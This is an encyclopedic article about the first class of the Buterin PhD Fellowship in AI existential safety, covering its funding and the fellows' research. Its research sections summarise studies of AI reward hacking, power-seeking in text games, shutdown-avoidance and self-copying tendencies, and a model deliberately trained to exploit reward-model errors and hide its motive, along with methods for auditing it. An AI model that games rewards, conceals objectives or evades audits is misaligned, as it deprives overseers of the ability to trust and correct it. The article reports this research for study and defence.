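# The First Class of the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety (2022)

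## How the fellowship was funded and the eight fellows chosen

The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety pays doctoral students to research how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and how to prevent one. It is run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit founded in 2014. FLI opened the first round of applications in September 2021 and awarded fellowships to eight students in 2022: Usman Anwar, Stephen Casper, Xin Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Zhijing Jin, Erik Jones, Alexander Pan and Johannes Treutlein. The fellowship is named after its donor, Vitalik Buterin, a programmer best known for co-founding the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

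FLI had made research grants before the fellowship. Soon after it started, Elon Musk gave it the seed money for what it calls the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. But FLI was still a small organisation in 2020. Its donors gave $481,825 that year and $670,530,459 in 2021, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.

### Buterin's donation

Most of that jump came from Shiba Inu, a joke digital currency named after a breed of dog. An anonymous developer who goes by Ryoshi created it in August 2020 and claimed to have given half of all the coins to Buterin. Ryoshi argued that the coin would "grow and survive" as long as Buterin did not sell. In May 2021 Buterin began giving coins away. Fortune (2021) reported that Buterin donated a tenth of the available coins to Covid-19 relief in India, and that the price then fell by 33%, cutting the coin's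 market value by nearly $4 billion. Selling much of such a large holding would lower the price, so dollar figures based on the quoted price may overstate the value of Buterin's gifts.

FLI received its share the same year. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page lists the gift as a "major unconditional contribution", part of which serves as an endowment, without giving an amount. The usual source for the amount is Bordelon (2024), *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, a POLITICO report. The tax filings are consistent with that figure and allow a rough estimate of what FLI got for the tokens. FLI recorded $670.5 million in contributions for 2021 and a $123.6 million loss on sales of assets, which leaves about $547 million. The estimate is rough because the contributions came from all donors and the loss covers every asset FLI sold that year.

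Little of this stayed on the books of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In accounts held in the German parliament's lobby register, FLI reported $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations and $150.8 million in investment losses for 2022. Its net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million that year. The accounts do not list the grant recipients. FLI's *Financial Statements* show that $45.2 million of its $45.4 million income in 2025 came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related non-profit whose board includes FLI's executive director. Much of Buterin's gift most likely moved into related foundations and now returns to FLI as yearly grants.

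FLI says Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and he has since criticised some of them. In an account published by the news site CoinDesk in March 2026, he said he had backed FLI for its broad plan to reduce existential risks, but that it had since turned to aggressive political and cultural campaigning on AI. He feared that this approach could prove authoritarian and fragile, and warned that regulation-first strategies tend to centralise power and are easy to evade. He also praised some of FLI's recent work, including a declaration on "pro-human AI" with signatories from across the political spectrum. The fellowship belongs to FLI's earlier agenda, which he says he meant to support.

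### The grants programme and the terms

Within weeks, FLI turned less than 5% of the estimated $547 million into a public grants programme. *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) announced a multi-year programme of $25 million for reducing existential risk, and credited both Buterin and "the Shiba Inu community". The Future of Life Institute (2021) also billed a podcast episode of 18 October 2021 as an announcement, though the first fellowships were already open by then.

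The programme had two arms. Shiba Inu Grants would fund projects, mainly in research and education, and Buterin Fellowships would fund people. In June 2021 the Future of Life Institute had not settled the details of the fellowships, but was considering a range from summer programmes for high-school students to postdoctoral posts. Its one example was a postdoctoral fellowship in AI safety, "tentatively" due to open in September. It promised to pay in ordinary money, not cryptocurrency. Besides AI, it hoped to fund work on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and anything else that might wreck international cooperation. The programme's opening round consisted of the PhD fellowship and a separate postdoctoral fellowship, both for AI existential safety.

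According to Will Jones (2022) in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*, FLI would fund five years of a fellow's PhD, with an extension possible. At universities in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, the funding covered tuition, fees and a stipend of up to $40,000 a year, plus $10,000 a year for research expenses such as travel and computing. Elsewhere, FLI would adjust the stipend to local conditions. Fellows could also expect invitations to workshops with other researchers in the field.

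At the full rate, the stipend and research money come to $50,000 a year, or $250,000 over five years, before tuition. This total is an illustration, not a record of actual payments. Two of the eight fellows, Chen in Zurich and Jin in Germany, were outside the three countries where the standard stipend applied, and tuition varies widely between the other six fellows' universities. The main financial terms have changed little since, though FLI later added a condition about jobs at AI companies and took no applications in autumn 2026.

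### What counts as AI existential safety

To qualify, a student had to work on "AI existential safety", which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) defines on its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page. FLI considers a catastrophe existential if it permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, for instance by causing human extinction.

The first part covers analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe and of which kinds of research could best reduce the risk. This would include a paper that specifies a property of AI systems that makes catastrophe more likely and offers a way to measure it, or a paper arguing that the field's existing list of technical problems is misguided. The second part covers technical work that could, if it succeeds, help reduce the existential risk from highly impactful AI to extremely low levels. One of FLI's examples is research on giving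 AI systems objectives that do not reward deceiving human overseers or amassing resources.

FLI also excludes work on preventing collisions between autonomous vehicles, even if it could save many lives, and work on making AI systems more competent in general, unless the researcher pursues it as part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. The same experiment on how an image classifier handles unfamiliar pictures could therefore qualify or not, depending on how the researcher justifies it. Reviewers have a lot of room for judgement, and it is hard to tell from a project's title whether it meets the definition.

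### From the call to the awards

FLI widened the eligibility rules while the round was open. In September 2021 the fellowship was aimed at people who would start a PhD in 2022, according to the *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at UC Berkeley. By 4 October, existing PhD students could also apply if they would not otherwise have funding to work on AI existential safety.

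The change may have mattered for half of the class. Announcements and biographies from around the time of the award describe Chen, Jenner, Pan and Treutlein as incoming students, and Anwar, Casper, Jin and Jones as PhD students. They give no starting dates, so the last four may not all have needed the wider rule.

Applications for the PhD award closed on 29 October and for the postdoctoral award on 5 November. Gilgallon (2021) stressed in the *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* that there were no geographic limits on applicants or host universities. FLI offered to refund short-listed applicants' fees for applying to up to five doctoral programmes and to invite them to a session on research groups where they could work on AI existential safety. FLI's eligibility text has also made the funding conditional on admission to a PhD programme and on an adviser who will confirm support for the student's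 safety research.

FLI received almost 100 applications from 18 countries, according to *FLI November 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021), and passed them to an external panel. The panel, which Will Jones later described as 25 "leading academics", selected eight PhD fellows and one postdoctoral fellow, Nisan Stiennon. Stiennon worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it means for a system to pursue goals. About one in eleven applications succeeded across the two competitions, but FLI did not say how many people applied for each, so the success rate for the PhD fellowship alone can't be calculated.

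It is unclear how the panel ranked the applicants. The eligibility rules and the definition of AI existential safety determined who could be considered, but FLI's announcements and fellowship page contain no scoring criteria and give no indication of how much weight reviewers gave to grades, published papers, the research proposal or the prospective adviser. The selection is therefore evidence that 25 outside academics preferred these nine to the rest of a small field, but it does not measure the fellows' promise against a known standard.

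The winners learned of their awards well before the public did. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' entry *Zhijing Jin, Future of Life Institute, Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship* (2022) is dated 4 May, and FLI presented the whole class in its July newsletter, published on 1 August.

### The eight fellows

The topics in this table follow the wording of FLI's announcement, and the advisers come from FLI's profile pages for the fellows.

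| Fellow | University or institute | Adviser | Research topic as announced | Also an Open Phil AI Fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usman Anwar | University of Cambridge | David Krueger | Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, impact regularizers, distribution generalization | Yes |
| Stephen Casper | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Interpretable and robust AI | No |
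| Xin Cynthia Chen | ETH Zurich | Andreas Krause | Safe reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Erik Jenner | UC Berkeley | Stuart Russell | Principled techniques for aligning even very powerful AI systems with human values | Yes |
| Zhijing Jin | Max Planck Institute | Bernhard Schölkopf | Natural language processing for social good; connecting it with causality | Yes |
| Erik Jones | UC Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt | Robustness of forthcoming machine learning systems | No |
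| Alexander Pan | UC Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt | Alignment, adversarial robustness, anomaly detection | No |
| Johannes Treutlein | UC Berkeley | Stuart Russell | Objective robustness and learned optimization | Yes |

Two of the fellows, Usman Anwar and Xin Cynthia Chen, proposed to work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Anwar's topics, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) page *Usman Anwar*, included inferring from an expert's behaviour which limits the expert respects (inverse constrained reinforcement learning) and penalising a system for side effects that its task does not require (impact regularizers). Chen was interested in settings where mistakes have serious consequences and people give the system little feedback, according to FLI's profile *Xin Cynthia Chen*.

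Treutlein's topic is the most abstract. "Learned optimization" is the possibility that training produces a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that this goal differs from the one its designers trained it on. "Objective robustness" is the corresponding safety property of keeping to the intended goal in situations unlike those in training. FLI's *Johannes Treutlein* profile also mentions building models with that property. Jenner, a physics graduate, had already studied the structure of reward functions and how to interpret learned ones, according to FLI's *Erik Jenner* profile, and wanted alignment techniques that would still work on much more powerful systems.

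The other four were closer to mainstream machine learning. Casper wanted mostly automated ways to find and fix flaws in how neural networks handle human-understandable concepts (FLI, *Stephen Casper*). Jones was studying new ways that systems fail at structured prediction, where the output is a complex structure instead of a single label (FLI, *Erik Jones*). FLI's *Alexander Pan* profile describes Pan's current project as using language to build harder-to-break value functions, which are a system's estimates of how good a situation is.

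Whether a project counts as AI existential safety depends a lot on the argument made for it, as Jin's topic shows. FLI's *Zhijing Jin* profile ties her research to two standard problems in the field: "outer alignment", giving a system the right objective, and "inner alignment", making sure that training instils it. Without that link, "social good" would sound like the valuable work that FLI places outside the fellowship. Jin planned to use methods for separating cause from correlation to make language models more robust and easier to explain.

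The competition was open to applicants from any country, but four of the eight fellows were at UC Berkeley, under two advisers. Russell, who advised Jenner and Treutlein, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which had circulated the call in September. Casper, Chen and Jenner had spent time there before their doctorates, and Stiennon held his postdoctoral fellowship there. In 2021 few universities had anyone able to supervise this kind of research, which may fully explain the concentration at Berkeley. FLI published no breakdown of applicants by university, so it is unclear whether Berkeley's share reflects the panel's preferences or the applicant pool.

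### Shared funding with Open Philanthropy

Anwar, Chen, Jenner, Jin and Treutlein also won PhD fellowships that season from Open Philanthropy, a large US grant-maker. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* page for 2022 marks the five with an asterisk among eleven new fellows. The two funders split the cost of their fellowships equally. The page mistakenly calls them "Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellows". All five were doctoral students, and the Future of Life Institute lists only Stiennon as a postdoctoral fellow for 2022.

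Open Philanthropy said somewhat more about its criteria, naming academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI central to one's research. It gave its fellows broad freedom to decide which research was most valuable. It put the cost of all eleven fellows at about $1.84 million over five years, an average of about $167,000 each.

On the illustrative figure of $250,000 per fellow before tuition, the split would cut FLI's share to $125,000 for each of the five, and its total for the class from $2 million to about $1.4 million. The split also limits how much of the five fellows' later work anyone can credit to FLI's money, because Open Philanthropy had judged them worth funding by its own process and might well have paid the full cost without FLI. Neither organisation announced a second funder on that scale for Casper, Jones or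 Pan, so it is easier to argue that the Buterin money made a difference for them, though strong doctoral students at MIT and Berkeley often have other ways to pay for a PhD.

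## The fellows' experiments on how AI systems behave

Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Zhijing Jin and Johannes Treutlein have all published experiments on how AI systems behave, mostly with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each worked with several co-authors. The order of names on a paper roughly indicates what each fellow contributed, because in machine learning the first authors usually do most of the work and the last author usually supervises.

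### Reward and ethics in text games

A system trained to maximise a reward may learn to deceive people or gather power if that increases the reward. In *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023), Pan, Chan and colleagues asked how often this happens and how to measure it in general-purpose models such as GPT-4. They built MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games in which the player reads a scene and picks what to do next, as in a Choose Your Own Adventure book. On his website, Pan lists himself as joint first author with Jun Shern Chan and Andy Zou and thanks FLI for his fellowship.

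The games contain more than half a million scenarios, most of them about dealing with other people. Language models labelled the scenarios, and the researchers wrote mathematical definitions for dozens of harmful behaviours. This let them compare an agent's reward with how much power it sought, how much it harmed others and how many ethical violations it committed. They found some tension between reward and ethical behaviour. They also tried using language models to steer agents towards less harmful choices, and concluded that designers can improve safety and competence at the same time.

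The main limitation is that the games are fiction, and a model's betrayal of a character in a story is weak evidence of how it would treat a real user. Any errors in the automatic labels also affect the scores, although the researchers found that language models labelled scenes better than human annotators did.

Pan was also the first author of *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), and Jones was the second. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the designers wanted, and "in-context" means it arises while a model is in use, without further training.

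Other researchers have since found the same problem in several settings. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Jane Pan, He and colleagues had one language model revise essays using feedback and ratings from another. The ratings rose while human judgments of the essays' quality stalled or fell. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) reports that four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, gamed their task specifications after only reflecting on earlier attempts. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) covers thousands of runs in which agents repeatedly optimised code, and treats reward hacking as a central failure mode of such systems. Some of the work is now on prevention. *Steering RL Training* compares interventions in a training environment with a known loophole.

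### Forecasting rare behaviour

A company may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries will probably not appear in the test but will almost certainly appear after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues asked whether a small test can predict such rare behaviours. Jones and Tong were joint first authors, and most of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

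Their method uses the randomness in a language model's output. The same query can produce a harmless answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. The chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour is its "elicitation probability", *p*. Two queries that both produced harmless answers in a test may have very different values of *p*, so measuring *p* gives more information than counting bad answers. The forecast works as follows:

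1. Draw a sample of queries from the same population as the queries expected after release.
2. Estimate *p* for each query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the model's probability of giving one particular answer.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope *a* is negative because high scores are rare.
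5. To forecast for *n* queries, set *S* to 1/*n*, find the matching score on the line and convert it back into a probability.

The result is a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries:

*Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp((log *n* + *b*) / *a*))

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many kinds of data, the largest values in big samples follow one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assumed one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is close to a straight line on these axes. They argued for this assumption by analogy with other regularities in language models and checked it by experiment.

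Suppose the riskiest query in a test of 1,000 has a *p* of 1% and the tenth riskiest has 0.01%. (These numbers are invented, and the line is fitted to two points instead of the usual ten.) The line through these points halves −log *p* each time the number of queries grows tenfold, which is equivalent to taking the square root of *p*. The forecast for the riskiest query is therefore 10% among 10,000 queries and about 32% among 100,000, although no query in the test exceeded 1%.

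The same line can also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer over a whole deployment, which can be high even when no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries had a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample instead of its extreme end. But 72% of the new method's forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value, so a minority must have missed by far more. The new method's forecasts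 were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The team also generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that adapt a model to a job, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. In this test, the forecasts had an average error of 0.05 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. The error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

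The method assumes that queries after release resemble those in the test. It can't account for users who find new uses for a model or adjust their queries in response to its answers. The experiments also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones requires six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but a forecast from only ten data points becomes less certain the further it extends.

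### Cooperation between AI agents

Jin's experiments test groups of models instead of single ones. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether language-model agents can share a resource without destroying it. Jin was joint first author with Giorgio Piatti and Max Kleiman-Weiner. The paper credits her PhD fellowships from FLI and Open Philanthropy, which ties it more directly to the fellowship than most of the work in this section.

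The researchers built a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and then all five see the catches and discuss them. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. Two other versions replace the lake with a pasture or a river at risk of pollution, but the mathematics is the same.

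An agent's payoff is its total catch. When the lake is full, the five agents can safely take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, which would give each agent 120 tons over twelve months. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and no one catches anything more. Each agent has an incentive to take a little more than the others. If one takes 30 tons while the other four take 10 each, it gains an extra 20 tons, but the lake recovers only to 60 tons and the safe catch falls from 10 tons each to 6.

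Eight of the thirteen models in the main comparison never kept the resource alive for all twelve months, and with several of them it collapsed in the first month of every run. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus (46.7%), GPT-4-turbo (40%), Qwen-110B (20%) and GPT-4 (6.7%). Each model had only 15 runs, so GPT-4o succeeded just one more time than Claude 3 Opus.

Much of the failure seems to come from poor foresight. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models to choose a sustainable catch on their own, even the best was right at most about 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also made the resource last longer. Discussion helped as well. Without it, agents overused the resource by 22%.

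The researchers also tried a prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They told agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, which lengthened survival by four months on average. The stated amount was the sustainable limit, which the models often miscalculated on their own, so the gain may have come more from being given the number than from moral reasoning.

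Other researchers have since worked with GovSim in papers including *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which studies agents that govern themselves. Jin also co-authored an April 2026 paper on whether elected leaders help groups of agents cooperate.

In a 2025 follow-up, Jin's group tested whether agents will pay into a common fund. Jin was last author. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a public goods game from economics with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round an agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and shares them equally, so an agent's payoff from this stage is:

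payoff = (20 − own contribution) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / (number of players)

When all seven play in one group, each token an agent contributes returns only about 0.23 tokens to that agent. Each round, agents choose between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't. With sanctions, an agent can spend one token to give another agent one token or take three away. Including the 20 extra tokens for this stage, each agent earns 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes. A lone free-rider among six full contributors would earn about 67 if nobody punished it.

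The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In the table, high contributors gave at least 15 of their 20 tokens and free-riders gave 5 or fewer.

| Model | Type | Average contribution (of 20) | High contributors | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 92% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 83% | 0% |
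| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 77% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 53% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | Reasoning | 12.6 | 66% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 11% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 0% | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | Reasoning | 9.2 | 44% | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 24% | 69% |

People in the original economics experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They punished more than they rewarded, while every model preferred rewards.

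The paper's title claims more than these figures can support. The ordinary and reasoning models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and OpenAI made all the reasoning models. Only o3-mini was tested at different levels of reasoning effort, and its average contributions rose across the three levels. It also free-rode most at the highest level, but that level had only one run. It is safer to conclude that o1-mini and o1-preview often free-rode and that better reasoning did not guarantee cooperation.

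Stronger models did better in GovSim while reasoning models did worse in the public goods game, possibly because the two games test different things. In GovSim, even a selfish agent has reason to protect the resource, so a model that plans ahead should do better. In the public goods game, a selfish agent that works out its best move will contribute nothing unless it expects sanctions. The models in both studies are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

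### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Treutlein's announced topic included the danger that a model learns a goal its designers did not intend. In 2025 he helped to build such a model on purpose, to see whether other researchers could work out what was wrong with it. Sam Marks, Treutlein and colleagues called this kind of investigation an alignment audit in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025).

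The hidden objective exploits a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model with a reward signal learned from people's judgements of its outputs. A second AI system, the reward model, supplies that signal by imitating those judgements, and it can make mistakes. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how the team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to take advantage of such mistakes:

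- The team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained the model on artificial documents that presented these errors as fact.
- They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and held back the other five.
- They also trained it never to admit why it behaved this way.

The finished model also exploited the five errors it had never practised. The only thing the 52 behaviours had in common was that the documents linked them to high scores. The team therefore concluded that the model had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, not just a list of separate habits.

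Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights (its internal parameters) and a sample of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* (2025). The fourth could only send queries and read the answers. The first three found the hidden objective, and the fourth did not.

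The successful teams found the small part of the training data that described the reward-model errors. A researcher on the fastest team did this in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text about unwanted AI behaviour located the same documents equally well. The autoencoder did better at the harder task of starting from a recipe with unexplained chocolate. It pointed to the reward-model errors, while a text search found only more recipes.

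Anthropic plausibly attributes the fourth team's failure to its lack of training data. But the team also lacked the weights, and with only one such team, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Researchers can score an audit of a deliberately trained model because they know the right answer. If a method fails on such a model, they have little reason to trust it on a real one. Success is weaker evidence, because an objective that arises naturally might come from the rewards themselves, with no training documents to explain it. Marks wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* that the documents' open discussion of the objective was "plausibly quite important" for every auditing method. Even with an empty prompt, the model mentioned the reward-model errors in 2.4% of its outputs. Marks expected a rate near zero if the documents had been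 mixed into the model's original training.

Later work supports this caution. Treutlein also co-authored *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which presented a public copy of the test model based on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Having the original model continue a third-person description of the assistant's strange behaviour had revealed the errors in 11.4% of samples, but this method almost never worked on the copy. In another blind test, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor with an automated assistant correctly classified all five models, but the assistant alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs.

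*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor that does not list Treutlein as an author, replaces the single test model with 56. Each model was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An automated investigator with ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time through ordinary conversation and 58% of the time with the best additional tool. Models trained on documents about their behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. The 2025 test model had learned about the reward-model errors from documents, so it was probably an easier target than a model that had learned its objective another way.

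## The fellows' work on learned planning, safety constraints and unsolved problems

Four of the fellows have also published work that depends less on watching how models behave. Erik Jenner and Usman Anwar looked for plans inside neural networks. Xin Cynthia Chen helped prove when a system can learn safe behaviour from examples. Anwar and Stephen Casper led long reviews of the field's unsolved problems.

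### Planning inside neural networks

An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden objective would also want to know whether it can plan towards one. A network that plays a game well may work out the consequences of its moves, or it may just have learned thousands of rules of thumb, and it's often impossible to tell which from its moves alone. Evidence of planning would make Treutlein's topic, learned optimization, less hypothetical.

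In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines a neural network with a separate search program, but the team used only the network, which picks a move in a single pass. Jenner led the project, and FLI was one of its funders.

The network keeps separate internal values, or activations, for each of the 64 squares. The researchers guessed that information about a future move would be stored in the activations for the square where the piece will land. To test this, they took 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In each puzzle the player moves, the opponent replies and the player makes a follow-up move.

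The team then trained a probe, a simple model that predicts one piece of information from the network's activations. Given the landing square of the first move, the probe identified the landing square of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy. Probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights reached only 15%, so the 92% accuracy was not due to the probe alone.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also tested whether the network relied on what the probe had found. They made a small change to the board that altered the network's preferred move, ran the network on the changed board, and copied one square's activations into a run on the original board. Copying the activations for the landing square of the follow-up move lowered the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, enough to cut its probability from 50% to 13%. Copying those for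 the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to cut the probability from 50% to about 37%.

They also found a single connection that often carries information from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's square. The strength of this connection is one of about 1.5 million similar numbers, and setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

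These puzzles are not typical chess positions. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The results were weaker in the other 17%. The team also examined only one line of play, so the study does not show whether the network compares alternatives.

Anwar's study, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), went further on that point. It examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game responds to its actions. Anwar and Stephen Chung contributed equally as second authors, and the acknowledgements credit Anwar's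 Buterin Fellowship.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions map the agent's intended route. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. As the agent ran, the mapped routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and longer routes that worked replaced some blocked ones. When the team made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plans that the probes read from it became more accurate.

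To test whether these plans control behaviour, the team built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probes' patterns to its activations, marking the short route as "never" and pointing the agent towards the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they added random patterns of similar strength.

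| Layer of the network | Agent's route: probe pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied a lot between patterns. This makes the box result in layer 1 the least convincing, but the gap in layer 3 is too large for general disruption to explain.

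The Sokoban experiment is stronger evidence of planning than the chess experiment. When Jenner and colleagues damaged a piece of information in the chess network, it played worse, so it relied on that information. Bush and colleagues replaced the Sokoban agent's plan with another, and the agent carried out the new one. However, they trained that agent themselves for a small puzzle, while other people had built the chess network to win games.

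Later work has extended and complicated Jenner's result on the chess network. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this look-ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's analyses on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network finds a correct solution and then loses it, and argues that learned habits can override look-ahead. An auditor who finds planning machinery in a network therefore can't assume that it determines the network's behavior.

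### Learning safety limits from examples

Chen's research aims to make a system safe by restricting what it may do, whatever its goal. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how a system could learn such restrictions by watching others. The second author, listed as "Xin Chen", is almost certainly the fellow, because the affiliation (ETH Zurich) and last author (Andreas Krause) match Chen's Future of Life Institute profile, and the acknowledgements include both of Chen's fellowships.

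A self-driving car might learn from human drivers who have different destinations and tastes but all respect the same limits on speed and distance. The car's designers don't know the drivers' goals or the exact limits. They can only measure features of the driving, such as how long each driver spends above a certain speed.

Let **f**(π) be the list of average feature totals for a way of behaving, π. (The totals give less weight to later events.) The method assumes that every safety cost is a weighted sum of these features, and that π is safe if each cost stays within its limit:

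cost(π) = **w** · **f**(π) ≤ *L*

The weights **w** and the limit *L* are unknown. Now suppose that drivers A and B are both safe, and that a car copies A on a share λ of its trips and B on the rest. Its average feature totals are a weighted average of theirs, so its cost is too:

cost(mixture) = λ cost(A) + (1 − λ) cost(B) ≤ λ*L* + (1 − λ)*L* = *L*

For example, suppose A averages 2 seconds of speeding and 6 seconds of driving too close per trip, while B averages 8 seconds and 1 second. The hidden rule is that the two numbers may add up to at most 10. A scores 8 and B scores 9, so both are safe. A car that tosses a coin before each trip to choose between driving like A and driving like B averages 5 seconds and 3.5 seconds, for a score of 8.5, so it obeys the rule without having access to it. But a car limited only by the highest value seen for each feature could reach 8 + 6 = 14 and break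 the rule.

The same argument works for any number of demonstrations and any number of limits. Any behaviour is safe if its feature totals match those of some mixture of the demonstrations, so the car can look for the best such behaviour for a new destination, even if nobody demonstrated it. Lindner and colleagues proved that these behaviours form the largest set that can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions, because for any behaviour outside it, some set of rules fits all the demonstrations and forbids that behaviour.

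The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- Every demonstration is safe, and all of them obey the same limits.
- The designers have a list of features from which they could calculate every safety cost as a weighted sum.
- They know the average feature totals of each demonstration. If they estimate the totals from a sample, small violations become possible.

The demonstrators' goals can be unknown, and the demonstrators don't have to be good at reaching them. Their goals and skill matter only for the separate proof that, with enough demonstrations, the method performs as well as the best safe behaviour. The limits apply to averages, so a car can satisfy them and still break a rule on a particular trip.

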